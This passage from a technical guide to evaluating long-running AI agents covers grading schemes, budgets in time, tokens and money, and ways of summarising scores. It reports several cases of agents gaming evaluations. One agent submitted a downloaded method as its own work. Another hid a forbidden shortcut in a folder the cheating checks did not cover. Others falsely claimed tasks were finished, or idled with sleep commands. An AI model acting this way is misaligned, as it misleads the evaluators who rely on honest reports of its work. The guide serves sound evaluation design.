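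The choice between these designs depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *EdgeBench* measures how well an agent uses authoritative feedback, such as an engineer gets from a client or a system already in use, but not how the agent would do without it. After hundreds of submissions, a high score from the judge could mean either a good solution or one fitted to the judge, so the score becomes more like a development score. OWE-Bench measures whether the work holds up on new cases and whether the agent can decide by itself when to stop. It doesn't measure how the agent responds to correction from the grader, and a low hidden score may reflect the practice cases rather than the agent's judgment. For example, in one task the agent practises on vibration data from some machines and has to find faults in others, so the practice data may not prepare it well for the test. An evaluator who wants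 both kinds of information could return scores from one hidden set during the run and base the final grade on another, but this requires preparing more cases.

Hu and colleagues keep the outer loop but add a reviewer, a second AI model that checks each submission for rule-breaking before the agent receives a score from private tests. They also limit submissions. The reviewer rejected one early entry in which Claude Opus 5.5 had downloaded part of the human-designed compression method and submitted it as its own work. A reviewer can catch copying, but it is less likely to notice an agent gradually fitting its work to the private tests, because each submission may look legitimate by itself. Such fitting could inflate the reported result, which is the best score on those same tests.

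Even a yes-or-no answer is feedback. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the harness checks an agent's work whenever the agent claims to have finished, and sends it back to work if the check fails. On tasks they never solved, GPT-6 Astra claimed to have finished 24 times on average, and MiniMax M3 58 times. To test whether agents can recognise finished work, an evaluator would have to end the run at the first claim.

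Evaluators also have to decide how much internet access to allow. Cole and colleagues let agents search a copy of the web dated 1 October 2026, before the tasks became public. The agents could read about methods but could not find solutions to the tasks or download code. In a comparison using five models, search access made no measurable difference to scores. ByteDance's researchers instead cut off network access on tasks where public data or code could reveal the answer.

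### Pass/fail or graded credit

The grader can give credit only for a finished task or for parts of it as well. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* divides each task into a small number of subtasks and grades each one between 0 and 1. The reward is the weighted average

R = (w₁r₁ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K),

where r₁ to r_K are the grades and w₁ to w_K the weights. The weights are equal unless the evaluators want the final goal to count for more. Some subtasks are yes-or-no, such as whether a service responds. Others measure how close a result is to the target, or what fraction of a game's levels the agent completes. An agent with grades of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 on four equal subtasks gets 0.625, whereas a pass/fail grader would give it zero.

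In the second version, Li and colleagues added 30 *reconstruction* tasks. The agent sees what a working program produced in six situations, such as aligning laser scans of a landscape, but not the program itself. It has to write its own version, which the grader runs in three more situations. A six-stage scale converts the results into partial credit. As mentioned earlier, scores on these tasks average 0.221 under pass/fail scoring and 0.653 under graded scoring.

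Graded credit is most useful when tasks are very hard. In the first version of the benchmark, 17 models attempted 46 tasks each, and only 6.4% of the runs reached a reward of 0.95. Another 30.8% made almost no progress, with rewards below 0.05. The remaining 62.8% fell in between, and a pass/fail grader would have counted them all as failures. Ten of the models completed no task perfectly, so counting perfect completions could not rank them against each other. Graded credit can also reveal improvement before it appears in the pass rate. Ninety runs earned rewards between 0.75 and 0.95, while 50 passed.

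The earlier objection that partial credit can reward useless work applies to some of the benchmark's own tasks. In one, the agent must take a processor design through the checks it needs before manufacture, including timing, layout and power. A design that fails any of these checks is not ready to manufacture, however many others it passes. In another, the agent plays chess against a far stronger program and earns more credit the longer it takes to lose. That may still be a sensible way to compare agents that would all lose.

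An agent can therefore earn a high average reward while leaving many tasks unfinished. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.69 over the 77 tasks of the second version, but completed only 33 of them perfectly. The average also depends on where the evaluators put the steps. If the first few stages of a ladder are easy, an agent can collect a lot of credit before it reaches the hard part. The difference between 0.221 and 0.653 therefore reflects both the progress agents made and how generously the evaluators credited it.

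Where the task allows it, it is better to make the essential requirements pass/fail and grade only what can reasonably vary. Liu and colleagues give zero to any program that fails a correctness check, however fast it is, and grade the rest on time saved. In the building task of Cole and colleagues, a design earns credit for low cost only after it passes the structural checks. When a task has no such division between requirements and quality, it makes sense to publish the average reward together with the share of tasks completed, as Li and colleagues do. The two measures can rank models differently, and in the first version of their benchmark the rank correlation between them was 0.74.

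### Validating the tasks and the grader

Before running any agents, the evaluator should run a solution known to work. Both versions of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* include a task only if its reference solution scores 1.0 on the hidden cases. This shows that the task is possible and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer. The check matters most for tasks that every agent fails. The second version has 77 tasks, 24 of which no model solved, and without reference solutions evaluators could not easily tell whether those 24 were hard or broken. The check does not show that the grader would accept correct solutions that work differently.

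When the ceiling is only an estimate, there may be no solution that reaches it, but the evaluator can still test the lower end of the scale. Cole and colleagues check that a missing or invalid submission gets the floor score and that the unchanged starting solution gets the expected baseline score.

The grader also needs to reject bad work, which can be tested directly by giving it invalid programs. Liu and colleagues prepared 14 variants of the programs in two of their tasks, eight of them invalid. The grader passed all six valid variants, and each invalid one failed the check it was designed to violate. One invalid variant left out the second of two required solutions and failed because its output was the wrong size. Four others changed one component of a language model and failed only when the whole application ran, so a grader that tested the component alone would have accepted them.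 The result is reassuring for those two tasks but provides little evidence about the other 30.

Evaluators can only plant the faults they think of, so it also helps to have agents look for weaknesses. Cole and colleagues told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the intended engineering, and in some trials gave them the grader's source code. In similar tests for *EdgeBench*, an agent found that the checks for cheating did not cover one folder. It moved a forbidden shortcut there and scored 0.980, while the best submission that followed the intended method scored 0.121. Evaluators who see a jump that large should read the solution before trusting the score.

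If the score depends on speed, the evaluator also needs to know how much the timing varies. Liu and colleagues ran all 32 original programs through the grader unchanged, and the measured speeds ranged from 0.923 to 1.017 times the baseline. An apparent gain of 1% or 2% on a single task could therefore easily be noise. They also cite a study that re-ran the reference solutions of other optimisation benchmarks on several machines and found that many tasks did not consistently meet the benchmarks' own rules for a valid task.

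The last thing to check is how task selection affects the scores. Of roughly 400 OWE-Bench tasks that passed automated checks, Cole and colleagues kept 26. One reason reviewers rejected tasks was the two-thirds limit mentioned earlier, applied to a frontier agent's average over three attempts. This limit automatically lowers scores. If an agent does well on 60 of 100 candidate tasks and the evaluators remove those 60, its average on the rest will be low however capable it is. The benchmark's scores therefore describe performance on tasks chosen to be difficult, not on engineering work in general.

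Filtering can also distort comparisons between models, because it removes tasks that the filter models do well on. The first version of *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* used only DeepSeek V4 Pro to adjust the difficulty of its tasks. Cole and colleagues used four models from two companies to reduce this bias. The four included GPT-6 Astra, which is second in their ranking, but not Claude Fable 5.2, which leads it by 10.4 points. That difference could explain some of the lead, although Fable 5.2 is also the newer model.

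No formula converts a score on filtered tasks into a score on ordinary ones. The most direct correction would be to run every model on a random sample of the tasks rejected as too easy and report those results separately. If that isn't feasible, the evaluator can publish how many tasks the difficulty filter removed and which models it used. The models' attempts from the filtering stage should not count towards their final scores. With only three attempts per task, some tasks stay in because the agent was unlucky, and counting those attempts would make it look weaker than it is.

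## Setting the budget: time, tokens and money

An evaluator can limit a run by time, steps, tokens or money, and the choice of unit can decide which model ranks first. Some evaluators set more than one limit. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gives each agent 10 hours and 5 million tokens, and lets it check how much of each is left.

### What each unit favours

A time limit resembles a real deadline and makes an evaluation easy to schedule, but it favours models that respond quickly. In tests by Li and colleagues, Hunyuan hy4 took about six times as long per step as MiniMax M3. Hunyuan hy4 completed fewer than 80 steps in three hours, although it needed a median of 58 steps to solve a task, compared with 68 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

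A step limit removes the effect of speed. Within 50 steps, GPT-6 Astra solved 22 of the 77 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14, and no other model solved more than 10. However, a step limit favours agents that do a lot of work in each step.

Tokens measure how much text a model reads and writes. For a model that only reasons, more tokens mean more time. *Timely Machine* (2026) points out that this no longer holds when an agent uses tools, because the total time then includes waiting for them. An agent can spend an hour of its time limit training a small model and use hardly any tokens.

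Token counts also depend on how the evaluator counts each type of token. Harnesses usually resend the history of the run at every step, and providers charge less for recently processed text that they have stored, known as cached input. *Agent in a Bottle* therefore counts a cached input token as a tenth of a new input token, and an output token as two new input tokens. A run with 1 million new input tokens, 20 million cached ones and 0.5 million output tokens uses 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 million of its budget, compared with 21.5 million if every token counted equally.

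A budget set in money combines all of this into one figure that matters to anyone paying for the work. It favours cheap models, and a price cut can change the ranking even if the models stay the same.

Most models also have a setting for how much they reason before each action, which works as a second budget inside the first. *Claw-Eval* (2026) ran two models at three settings on 161 tasks and counted a task as solved only if all three attempts succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 23.6 points from the lowest setting to the highest, while GPT-5.4's three results were within 3.7 points of each other.

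### Scores at different time limits

Cole and colleagues ran six models on all 26 OWE-Bench tasks at seven shortened time limits, which doubled from 1/128 of the full limit to half of it. Each model made four attempts per task at each shortened limit and eight at the full one. On a task with an eight-hour limit, the shortest runs lasted less than four minutes. The table gives the average normalised score, in percent, at six of the eight limits.

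| Model | 1/128 | 1/32 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | Full | Share of full limit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.9 | 9.0 | 22.1 | 34.1 | 43.5 | 54.6 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.1 | 14.7 | 27.6 | 32.3 | 38.6 | 44.2 | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 14.4 | 21.4 | 31.6 | 41.6 | 75% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.7 | 14.7 | 26.6 | 32.1 | 37.2 | 41.2 | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.1 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 9.6 | 12.4 | 56% |
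| GLM-5.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 | 9.2 | 11.8 | 74% |

Every model scored higher each time the limit doubled. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full one. Fable 5.2 drew level at a quarter and was 10 points ahead at the full limit. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed both GPT models at all the shorter limits and caught up with GPT-6.1 Sol only at the full one.

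The two GPT models use nearly all the time they get. They often run commands in the background so they can keep working while they wait for results. The Claude models stop on their own, Fable 5.2 after 82% to 88% of the time allowed and Opus 5.5 after 60% to 75%, whatever the limit. At the shortest limit, 90% of Astra's runs and 1% of Opus's ran out of time. Doubling the time limit adds about 5 points for the GPT models throughout, but for the Claude models the gain grows from about 2 points to about 10 as the limit gets longer.

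The full limit may not be the end of these changes. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give a simple test for whether a score has levelled off. If y(B) is the score at the largest budget tested and y(B/2) the score at half of it, the rate of improvement is

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

in points per tenfold increase in budget. They treat a rate below 1 as a plateau. They use the test for tokens, but it works for time limits too. The smallest gain from the last doubling in the table is GLM-5.3's 2.6 points, which gives 2.6 / 0.301, or about 8.6. Fable 5.2's 11.1 points give about 37. None of the six models has levelled off, so a longer limit could change the order again.

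The leader changes when Cole and colleagues plot the same runs' scores against tokens or cost. Astra scores highest for any given number of tokens, up to the most it used. Fable 5.2 overtakes it only by using more tokens than Astra does at any limit. At the full limit, Fable 5.2 uses 211 million tokens per attempt and Astra uses 89 million. GPT-6.1 Sol scores highest for a given cost between about $0.33 and $50 per attempt. At the full limit, Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol but costs $234.63 per attempt, compared with Sol's $52.12.

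A low price per attempt does not guarantee good value. A full-length run by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash costs about $1.40 and scores 12.4%. Sol scores 14.7% for the same money in 1/32 of the time limit.

### Whether a short test can stand in for a long one

A short test is sometimes enough to find the best model. In the three-hour runs by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra led throughout and solved 34 of its 36 tasks in the first hour. (These counts come from half-hourly checks and differ slightly from the final scores.) The ranking below it took longer to settle. Across all models, 42% of solves came after the first hour and 21% after the second. A one-hour limit would have put Hunyuan hy4 ninth instead of fourth and DeepSeek V4 Pro thirteenth instead of eighth. On OWE-Bench, a short test would have picked the wrong leader.

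Short limits can also make models look less capable than they are. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, studied this with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. About 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so each further gain took twice as many additional tokens as the one before.

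AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates how much the token budget affects a model's time horizon, defined here as the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For the best models on narrow cybersecurity tasks, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. AISI explains that tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the budget also affects how fast progress appears. The trend across the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

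But the benefit varies a lot between subjects. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, compared the budgets that evaluators usually allow with much larger ones. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though they tested only 12 of the problems. Going from 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, where the usual budget was already large. On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, a budget hundreds of times larger also added only 0.3 points.

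Some of these gains come from extra guesses. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers and scored only the best one. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, a larger budget added 15.5 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 8.3 points when it was not. A user who needs one answer and can't check it would probably gain less than 8.3 points.

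Running out of tokens does not prove that the budget was too small. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly hit its token limit on security tasks. Much larger budgets barely raised its success rate, which suggests that it was using the tokens unproductively. Evaluators have to check whether the score is still rising with the budget, as in the plateau test above.

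Another way to shorten a test is to split a long task into stages and test each one separately. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) explains how to predict the result of a full run by multiplying the pass rates for each stage. If an agent passes the first stage 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time, it should pass both 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the time. If it passes both only 30% of the time, something about the long run is making it harder, such as early mistakes that cause trouble later. The paper cites a benchmark on which agents scored about 80% or more on separate milestones, each from a clean starting point, while the best score for continuous work was 38%. Multiplication alone could explain much of that drop, because an agent with an 80% chance at each of four stages would pass all four only 41% of the time. Stage results help find where an agent fails, but only full runs can show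 whether multiplying those results gives an accurate prediction.

A third option is to stop runs whose outcome already seems clear. *EarlyEval* (2026) trains a predictor to monitor each run, ends the run once the predictor predicts success or failure with enough confidence, and records that prediction as the score. This suits pass/fail tasks better than tasks with open-ended scores, which may still improve in the last few hours.

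### The limit the agent is told

An evaluator could save money by running each agent once at the longest limit and reading off its score at earlier times. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) favours this kind of comparison because the model, the task and the run stay the same. But this method is accurate only if the agent would have worked the same way under a shorter limit.

Cole and colleagues tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 on two tasks. Within each task, they changed only the time limit and the instructions stating it, keeping the model, tools and harness the same. On the aircraft-design task, they compared 48 runs with an eight-hour limit and 96 with a four-hour limit, alternating the launches so that changes in the provider's service would affect both groups. On the storm-surge forecasting task, they compared 48 runs at each limit, with both groups running at the same time.

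The longer limit raised Opus's average score by 14.3 points on the aircraft task (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 20.7) and by 7.1 points on the storm-surge task (3.6 to 10.5). No run in either group reached its limit, so the shorter limit cannot have lowered scores by cutting work off. Most of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours, 38 of 48 on aircraft design and 40 of 48 on storm surges. The difference must therefore come from how Opus planned its work around the time limit.

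The logs of the aircraft task show how this happened. Each agent gets twelve test flights, and Opus always used all of them. With a four-hour limit, it made its last flight after a median of 51 minutes. With an eight-hour limit, the median was 79 minutes, because the longer limit led it to do more work between flights. After the last flight, it usually submitted its design within about 20 minutes, often with hours to spare. In one run it explained, "I have about three hours left but no flight tests remaining".

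Raising the limit to sixteen hours added another 10.8 points, and Opus worked for 8.9 hours on average instead of 2.5. This result is slightly weaker evidence, because the two groups ran three days apart. GLM-5.3 worked for about 1.6 hours and got the same score whether the limit was eight hours or sixteen.

Given these results, an evaluator can't always use a long run's score partway through to estimate what a model would achieve with a shorter limit. Most of Cole and colleagues' eight-hour aircraft runs had reached their final scores by four hours, so cutting them off then would have overstated what Opus achieves with a four-hour limit. The shortcut worked better on two other tasks, designing concrete buildings and arranging a program's functions in memory, where half-length runs scored about the same as full-length runs had at their halfway point. An evaluator can check the shortcut with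 a few real runs at the shorter limit.

How a model responds to a stated budget depends partly on its training. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) describes agents trained to work within stated budgets, which generally used more steps and tokens when the budget was larger. This skill does not seem to come automatically with general ability. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to estimate how much budget they still needed, and found that this ability correlated only weakly with general strength, at about 0.35.

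### Time allowed and time used

A long time limit produces a long run only if the agent keeps working. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 665 runs on AUTOLAB, the benchmark by Xu and colleagues with limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs, the agent chose to stop, typically after using about a third of its time. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two much longer projects in which the agents spent less than half of their budget for model calls. One agent declared its paper finished seven hours early, shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper.

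These early stops affect rankings. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stopped after a median of 21% of the time allowed. In Zheng and colleagues' analysis of seven models, GPT-5.5 ranked seventh and Gemini 3.1 Pro sixth by improvement per hour allowed, but they ranked second and first by improvement per hour worked. The second measure favours agents that stop early, because improvement is usually fastest at the start. But GPT-5.5 still ranked third and Gemini 3.1 Pro first when Zheng and colleagues compared all seven models over the same early part of the run.

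Stopping early lowered the agents' final scores. Zheng and colleagues compared stopped runs with runs by the same model on the same task that had similar scores at the stopping point but continued. Those that continued gained another 4.8 points on average by the deadline. A harness can prevent the agent from stopping, as *EdgeBench*'s does, but the test then no longer measures whether the agent can judge when to finish.

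Agents vary in how closely they follow a request to work for a set time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) added such a request to 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 4%. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer and Fable 5.1 about twice as long, although Fable 5.1 increased its working time much more on open-ended tasks.

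Even an agent that finishes on time may not have been working throughout. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the logs of 49 such runs by Astra on tasks with tools. Near the end, the agent was still doing useful work in 11 runs and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it had apparently finished and then ran a sleep command until the time was up. The longest time requests raised the score on only about a quarter of tasks, though many of these tasks were questions with a single right answer, where extra hours help little.

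### A worked cost plan

The basic cost of an evaluation is tasks × runs per task × hours per run × price per hour. The price per hour includes both the model and the machine it works on.

Model prices per hour are not published, but the OWE-Bench results allow a rough estimate. The 26 tasks have a combined limit of 257 hours, an average of 9.9 hours each. Fable 5.2 uses 86% of that, about 8.5 hours, and costs $105.08 per attempt, or about $12 an hour. The same calculation gives about $6 an hour for GPT-6.1 Sol and $25 for GPT-6 Astra.

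Suppose an evaluator wants to test these three models on 20 tasks, with five runs per task and an eight-hour limit per run. That makes 20 × 5 × 8 = 800 hours per model. Suppose also that five of the tasks need a graphics processor at $3 an hour and the rest need an ordinary machine at $0.50 an hour (both prices are invented). The machines then cost 200 × $3 + 600 × $0.50 = $900 per model.

| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
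|---|---|---|---|
| Model, 800 hours | $4,800 | $9,600 | $20,000 |
| Machines | $900 | $900 | $900 |
| 10% for repeated runs | $570 | $1,050 | $2,090 |
| Total | $6,270 | $11,550 | $22,990 |

Running all three models costs $40,810. With 20 runs going at once, each model takes at least 40 hours. The reserve for repeated runs may be too small. In the storm-surge experiment, an outage stopped 49 runs partway, and Cole and colleagues had to repeat the whole set.

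The plan assumes every run lasts eight hours, so it overstates the cost of models that stop early. It also assumes every hour costs the same, but later hours usually cost more because the agent resends a longer history at each step. Li and colleagues estimate that the third hour of their runs accounted for 51% of the spending and 21% of the solves. Their estimate leaves out the discount for cached input, so the real difference is smaller.

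Testing at shorter limits as well would show whether the ranking of models depends on the limit. One run at each of a half, a quarter and an eighth of the full limit takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 hours, so two such sets for each of the 20 tasks would add only 280 hours per model, or 35%. If money is short, reducing the number of full-length runs per task from five to four would offset more than half of the added hours.

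For pass/fail tasks, Irregular suggests choosing the budget by *cost per success*, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten runs at $2 each produce one success, ten at $5 produce four, and ten at $10 produce five. The costs per success are $20, $12.50 and $20, so the middle budget is the best value. An evaluator who wants to know what a model is capable of should still use the largest budget, because it produces the most successes.

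Evaluators can also save on repeated runs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents a tool that stops repeating a task once the estimate of the model's performance is precise enough. It saved 57% to 97% of planned runs on public benchmarks with mostly short tasks. The tool can cut far fewer runs from a plan with only five per task, as AISI acknowledges, but each run it avoids saves more money.

### What to report beside a score

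A reader needs the following information to interpret a score from an iterative test:

- The limit in every unit that applied, what the instructions told the agent about it, and whether the agent could check how much was left.
- The average share of the limit that each model used, and the share of runs that the limit cut off.
- Whether the harness let the agent stop by itself.
- The model version, its reasoning setting, the provider, and the average time per step.
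- Tokens per run, with new input, cached input and output listed separately.
- The cost per run, the date of the prices, and the cost of hardware as a separate figure.
- The number of runs per task, including any that the evaluator repeated or left out, and why.
- The score at one or more shorter limits, with a note on whether those scores come from separate runs or from cutting long runs short.

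## Summarising improvement within a run

A long run can leave hundreds of scored versions of the agent's work, and an evaluator has to condense the scores into a few numbers to compare runs. Each summary keeps some features and drops others, so two reasonable summaries can rank agents differently.

### Six submissions worked by hand

The table shows an invented eight-hour run with six submissions, each scored from 0 to 100. The *current score* is the score of the latest submission.

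| Hour | Current score | Best so far | New best? | Drop from peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | Yes | 0 |
| 3 | 35 | 40 | No | 5 |
| 5 | 60 | 60 | Yes | 0 |
| 6 | 25 | 60 | No | 35 |
| 8 | 50 | 60 | No | 10 |

The simplest summary is the score at fixed times. After four hours, the best-so-far score is 40 and the current score is 35; after eight hours, they are 60 and 50. These figures are easy to read, but they depend on which times the evaluator picks. For example, reporting scores only at four hours would miss the breakthrough at hour 5.

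The *area under the curve*, divided by the run's length, gives the average score over the whole run. The best-so-far score is 0 for the first hour, 20 for the second, 40 for the next three and 60 for the last three, so the average is (0 + 20 + 120 + 180) / 8 = 40. The same calculation for the current score gives 30. An agent that submitted nothing until hour 7 and then scored 60 would have the same final best score but an average of 7.5.

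An agent can get a large area by scoring well early, without improving afterwards. One that scored 46 at hour 1 and never did better would also average about 40. To isolate improvement, the evaluator can subtract the first score from every later score. From hour 1 onward, the agent in the table averages about 26 points above its first submission, while the agent that stayed at 46 averages zero.

We also need a rule for runs that end early. If the agent in the table had stopped after its submission at hour 5, dividing the area by five hours would give 28, while carrying the score of 60 forward to hour 8 would give 40. Carrying the score forward is usually better because it measures every run over the same period.

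Half of the submissions in the table set a new best. This share describes how an agent works, but it is a poor way to rank agents, because an agent can reach 100% by submitting only tiny, safe improvements. In the 12-hour runs of *EdgeBench*, GPT-5.4 had the highest share of five models but finished behind two of them. Claude Opus 4.8 finished first, although it submitted less often than GPT-5.5.

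### What the best-so-far score hides

The best-so-far score stays at 60 through the last three hours of the table, while the score of the agent's current version falls to 25 and recovers to 50. If the final submission counts, the user gets the version that scored 50. That score is 83% of the agent's peak (50 / 60), and the agent has recovered 25 of the 35 points it lost at hour 6.

Scores can also fall during real runs. Li and colleagues scored three-hour runs every 30 minutes on a scale from 0 to 1, and found 65 runs that ended more than 0.05 below their score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these were on games or puzzles, where a later move can ruin a good position or overwrite useful output. A curve of the best score so far would hide these declines because it can only stay flat or rise.

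In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built separate measures for reaching a good score and for keeping it. They ran seven models on the 36 AUTOLAB tasks and had the agents save a version after each iteration. The first measure averages progress in the best-so-far score over the early, middle and late parts of a run. The second combines the share of the peak score that remains at the end with how fully and quickly the agent recovers from drops. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar final scores, 0.663 and 0.652, and both got 0.555 on the first measure, but Gemini scored higher on the second, 0.920 to 0.858.

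The second measure also varied by type of task. It was lowest, at 0.743, on tasks about developing AI models, and reached 0.924 on programming graphics chips, where agents found good solutions least often but rarely lost them. A high value isn't always a sign of strength. LongCat-2.0 had the highest value of the seven models but finished sixth, and an agent that takes no risks will have few drops to recover from.

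The best-so-far score is fair only if the agent could have known which version was best. On *EdgeBench* the judge returns scores, so the agent can keep its top version. On OWE-Bench the agent doesn't see the hidden scores, so picking the best submission takes hindsight. Cole and colleagues also graded the earlier submissions and found that the version an agent chose to hand in was, on average, less than 2 points below its best. The gap was nearly 5 points of reward on the aircraft task, because some agents kept working past their best design and submitted a worse one.

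Part of any such gap is noise. If an agent submits ten equally good versions to a grader with random error, the highest score will overstate how good they are. On the concrete-building and machine-part tasks, Cole and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the grader. A drop in the current score can also be misleading, because an automatic snapshot may record the agent's work halfway through a rewrite.

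Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a compromise in its test on the card game Earthborne Rangers. An agent plays ten games, and its score is the higher of its last two results. The agent knows this from the start, so it can experiment in the first eight games without penalty. A lucky early win also doesn't count. The method suits tasks that an agent can restart, but it would not work for a single program that the agent improves for twelve hours.

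### The EdgeBench results over twelve hours

*EdgeBench* reports average best-so-far scores at several points during a run for five models from the first half of 2026, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model had three 12-hour runs on each of the 134 tasks.

| Time | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 h | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
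| 4 h | 45.7 | 42.1 | 34.0 | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| 6 h | 48.1 | 44.5 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 29.0 |
| 8 h | 49.8 | 46.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 29.9 |
| 10 h | 50.9 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 36.5 | 30.9 |
| 12 h | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

The five models rank in the same order at every time shown, and each reached between 70% and 76% of its 12-hour score within two hours. Two hours would have been enough to rank them, but the gaps between them changed afterwards. GPT-5.4's lead over GLM-5.1 fell from 3.7 points after two hours to 1.9 after twelve.

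Opus 4.8 came first in all six task families, with 12-hour averages ranging from 67.4 in software engineering to 36.5 in optimisation. Its lead over GPT-5.5 in games was 0.2 points. GLM-5.1 was fourth overall but beat GPT-5.4 on professional work such as financial and legal documents, 43.5 to 38.8. On formal mathematics, where agents write computer-checked proofs, GLM-5.1 scored 24.6 and GPT-5.4 scored 40.8.

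Opus's overall lead may be partly due to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. Opus ran mostly with a window of 1 million tokens, while the GPT models had about 256,000. ByteDance's researchers tested Opus with both 1 million and 200,000 tokens on 42 tasks, and the larger window raised its score by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve. Opus's final lead over GPT-5.5 is 2.9 points, so the two might have scored about the same with equal windows.

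That comparison also shows why it is useful to read a whole curve. The two versions of Opus were already 5.8 points apart at two hours, and the gap then narrowed slightly. The larger window therefore helped in the first two hours but did not make Opus improve faster afterward.

### Fitting a curve to the average

Instead of listing scores at six times, ByteDance's researchers describe each model's average with a formula:

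S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S(t) is the average best-so-far score after t hours. The *ceiling*, S_max, is the score that the curve approaches but never reaches. It is estimated by fitting the curve to data, unlike the ceilings that evaluators set in advance to normalise scores. The *midpoint*, t_mid, is the time at which the curve reaches half its ceiling. The *steepness*, β, determines how concentrated the improvement is around the midpoint. The curve is called a *log-sigmoid* because it has an S shape when plotted against the logarithm of time, where each doubling of time takes up the same width.

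Suppose S_max is 60, t_mid is 2 hours and β is 0.8. After half an hour, t_mid / t is 4, and 4^0.8 is about 3.03, so the score is 60 / (1 + 3.03), or about 15. The table shows the score at later times and the effect of halving β.

| | 0.5 h | 2 h | 12 h | 72 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8 | 15 | 30 | 48 | 57 |
| β = 0.4 | 22 | 30 | 40 | 48 |

With a β of 0.8, the ten hours after the midpoint add 18 points and the next sixty add about 8. With a β of 0.4, the score starts higher, but much of the improvement comes later, and after three days the score is still 12 points below its ceiling.

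The formula fits the *EdgeBench* averages closely. R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, was at least 0.997 for each of the five models over 12 hours. The researchers also ran four models for 28 hours on 80 tasks and two models for 72 hours on 18 tasks, and R² was at least 0.993 throughout. The formula also describes each of the six task families, although the averages are noisier in families with few tasks.

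Such a high R² is easy to achieve here, because a best-so-far score never falls and averaging it over many tasks removes most of the noise. Almost any flexible rising curve will follow it closely. Even a straight line fitted against the logarithm of time had a typical error of only 0.72 points out of 100, compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid.

As a harder test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours of each model's average and used it to predict the rest, up to 12 hours. The typical error was below 1 point for all five models. GPT-5.4's average differed most from its forecast, possibly because its service failed more often in the second half of the runs. But the five averages rose by only 2.0 to 4.5 points from hour 6 to hour 12, so a forecast of no change would also have been within a few points. Predicting a three-day score from the first six hours would be a much stronger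 test.

The ceiling is the least reliable of the three parameters, as the fitted values show:

| Model | Ceiling | Midpoint | Steepness | Actual score at 12 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55 | 0.8 h | 0.93 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | 0.9 h | 0.53 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52 | 1.2 h | 0.49 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 63 | 4.8 h | 0.44 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 0.9 h | 0.93 | 31.0 |

GLM-5.1 has the highest fitted ceiling but was fourth after 12 hours. By then Opus had reached 93% of its ceiling and GLM only 59%, so GLM's ceiling depends mostly on what the formula predicts beyond the data. If both curves held, GLM would overtake Opus after roughly two weeks of continuous work, about thirty times as long as the runs used for the fit. *EdgeBench* warns against treating the ceiling as an absolute limit. Evaluators who use the formula should compare models at run lengths that were actually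 tested rather than rank them by ceiling.

### A proposed explanation for the shape

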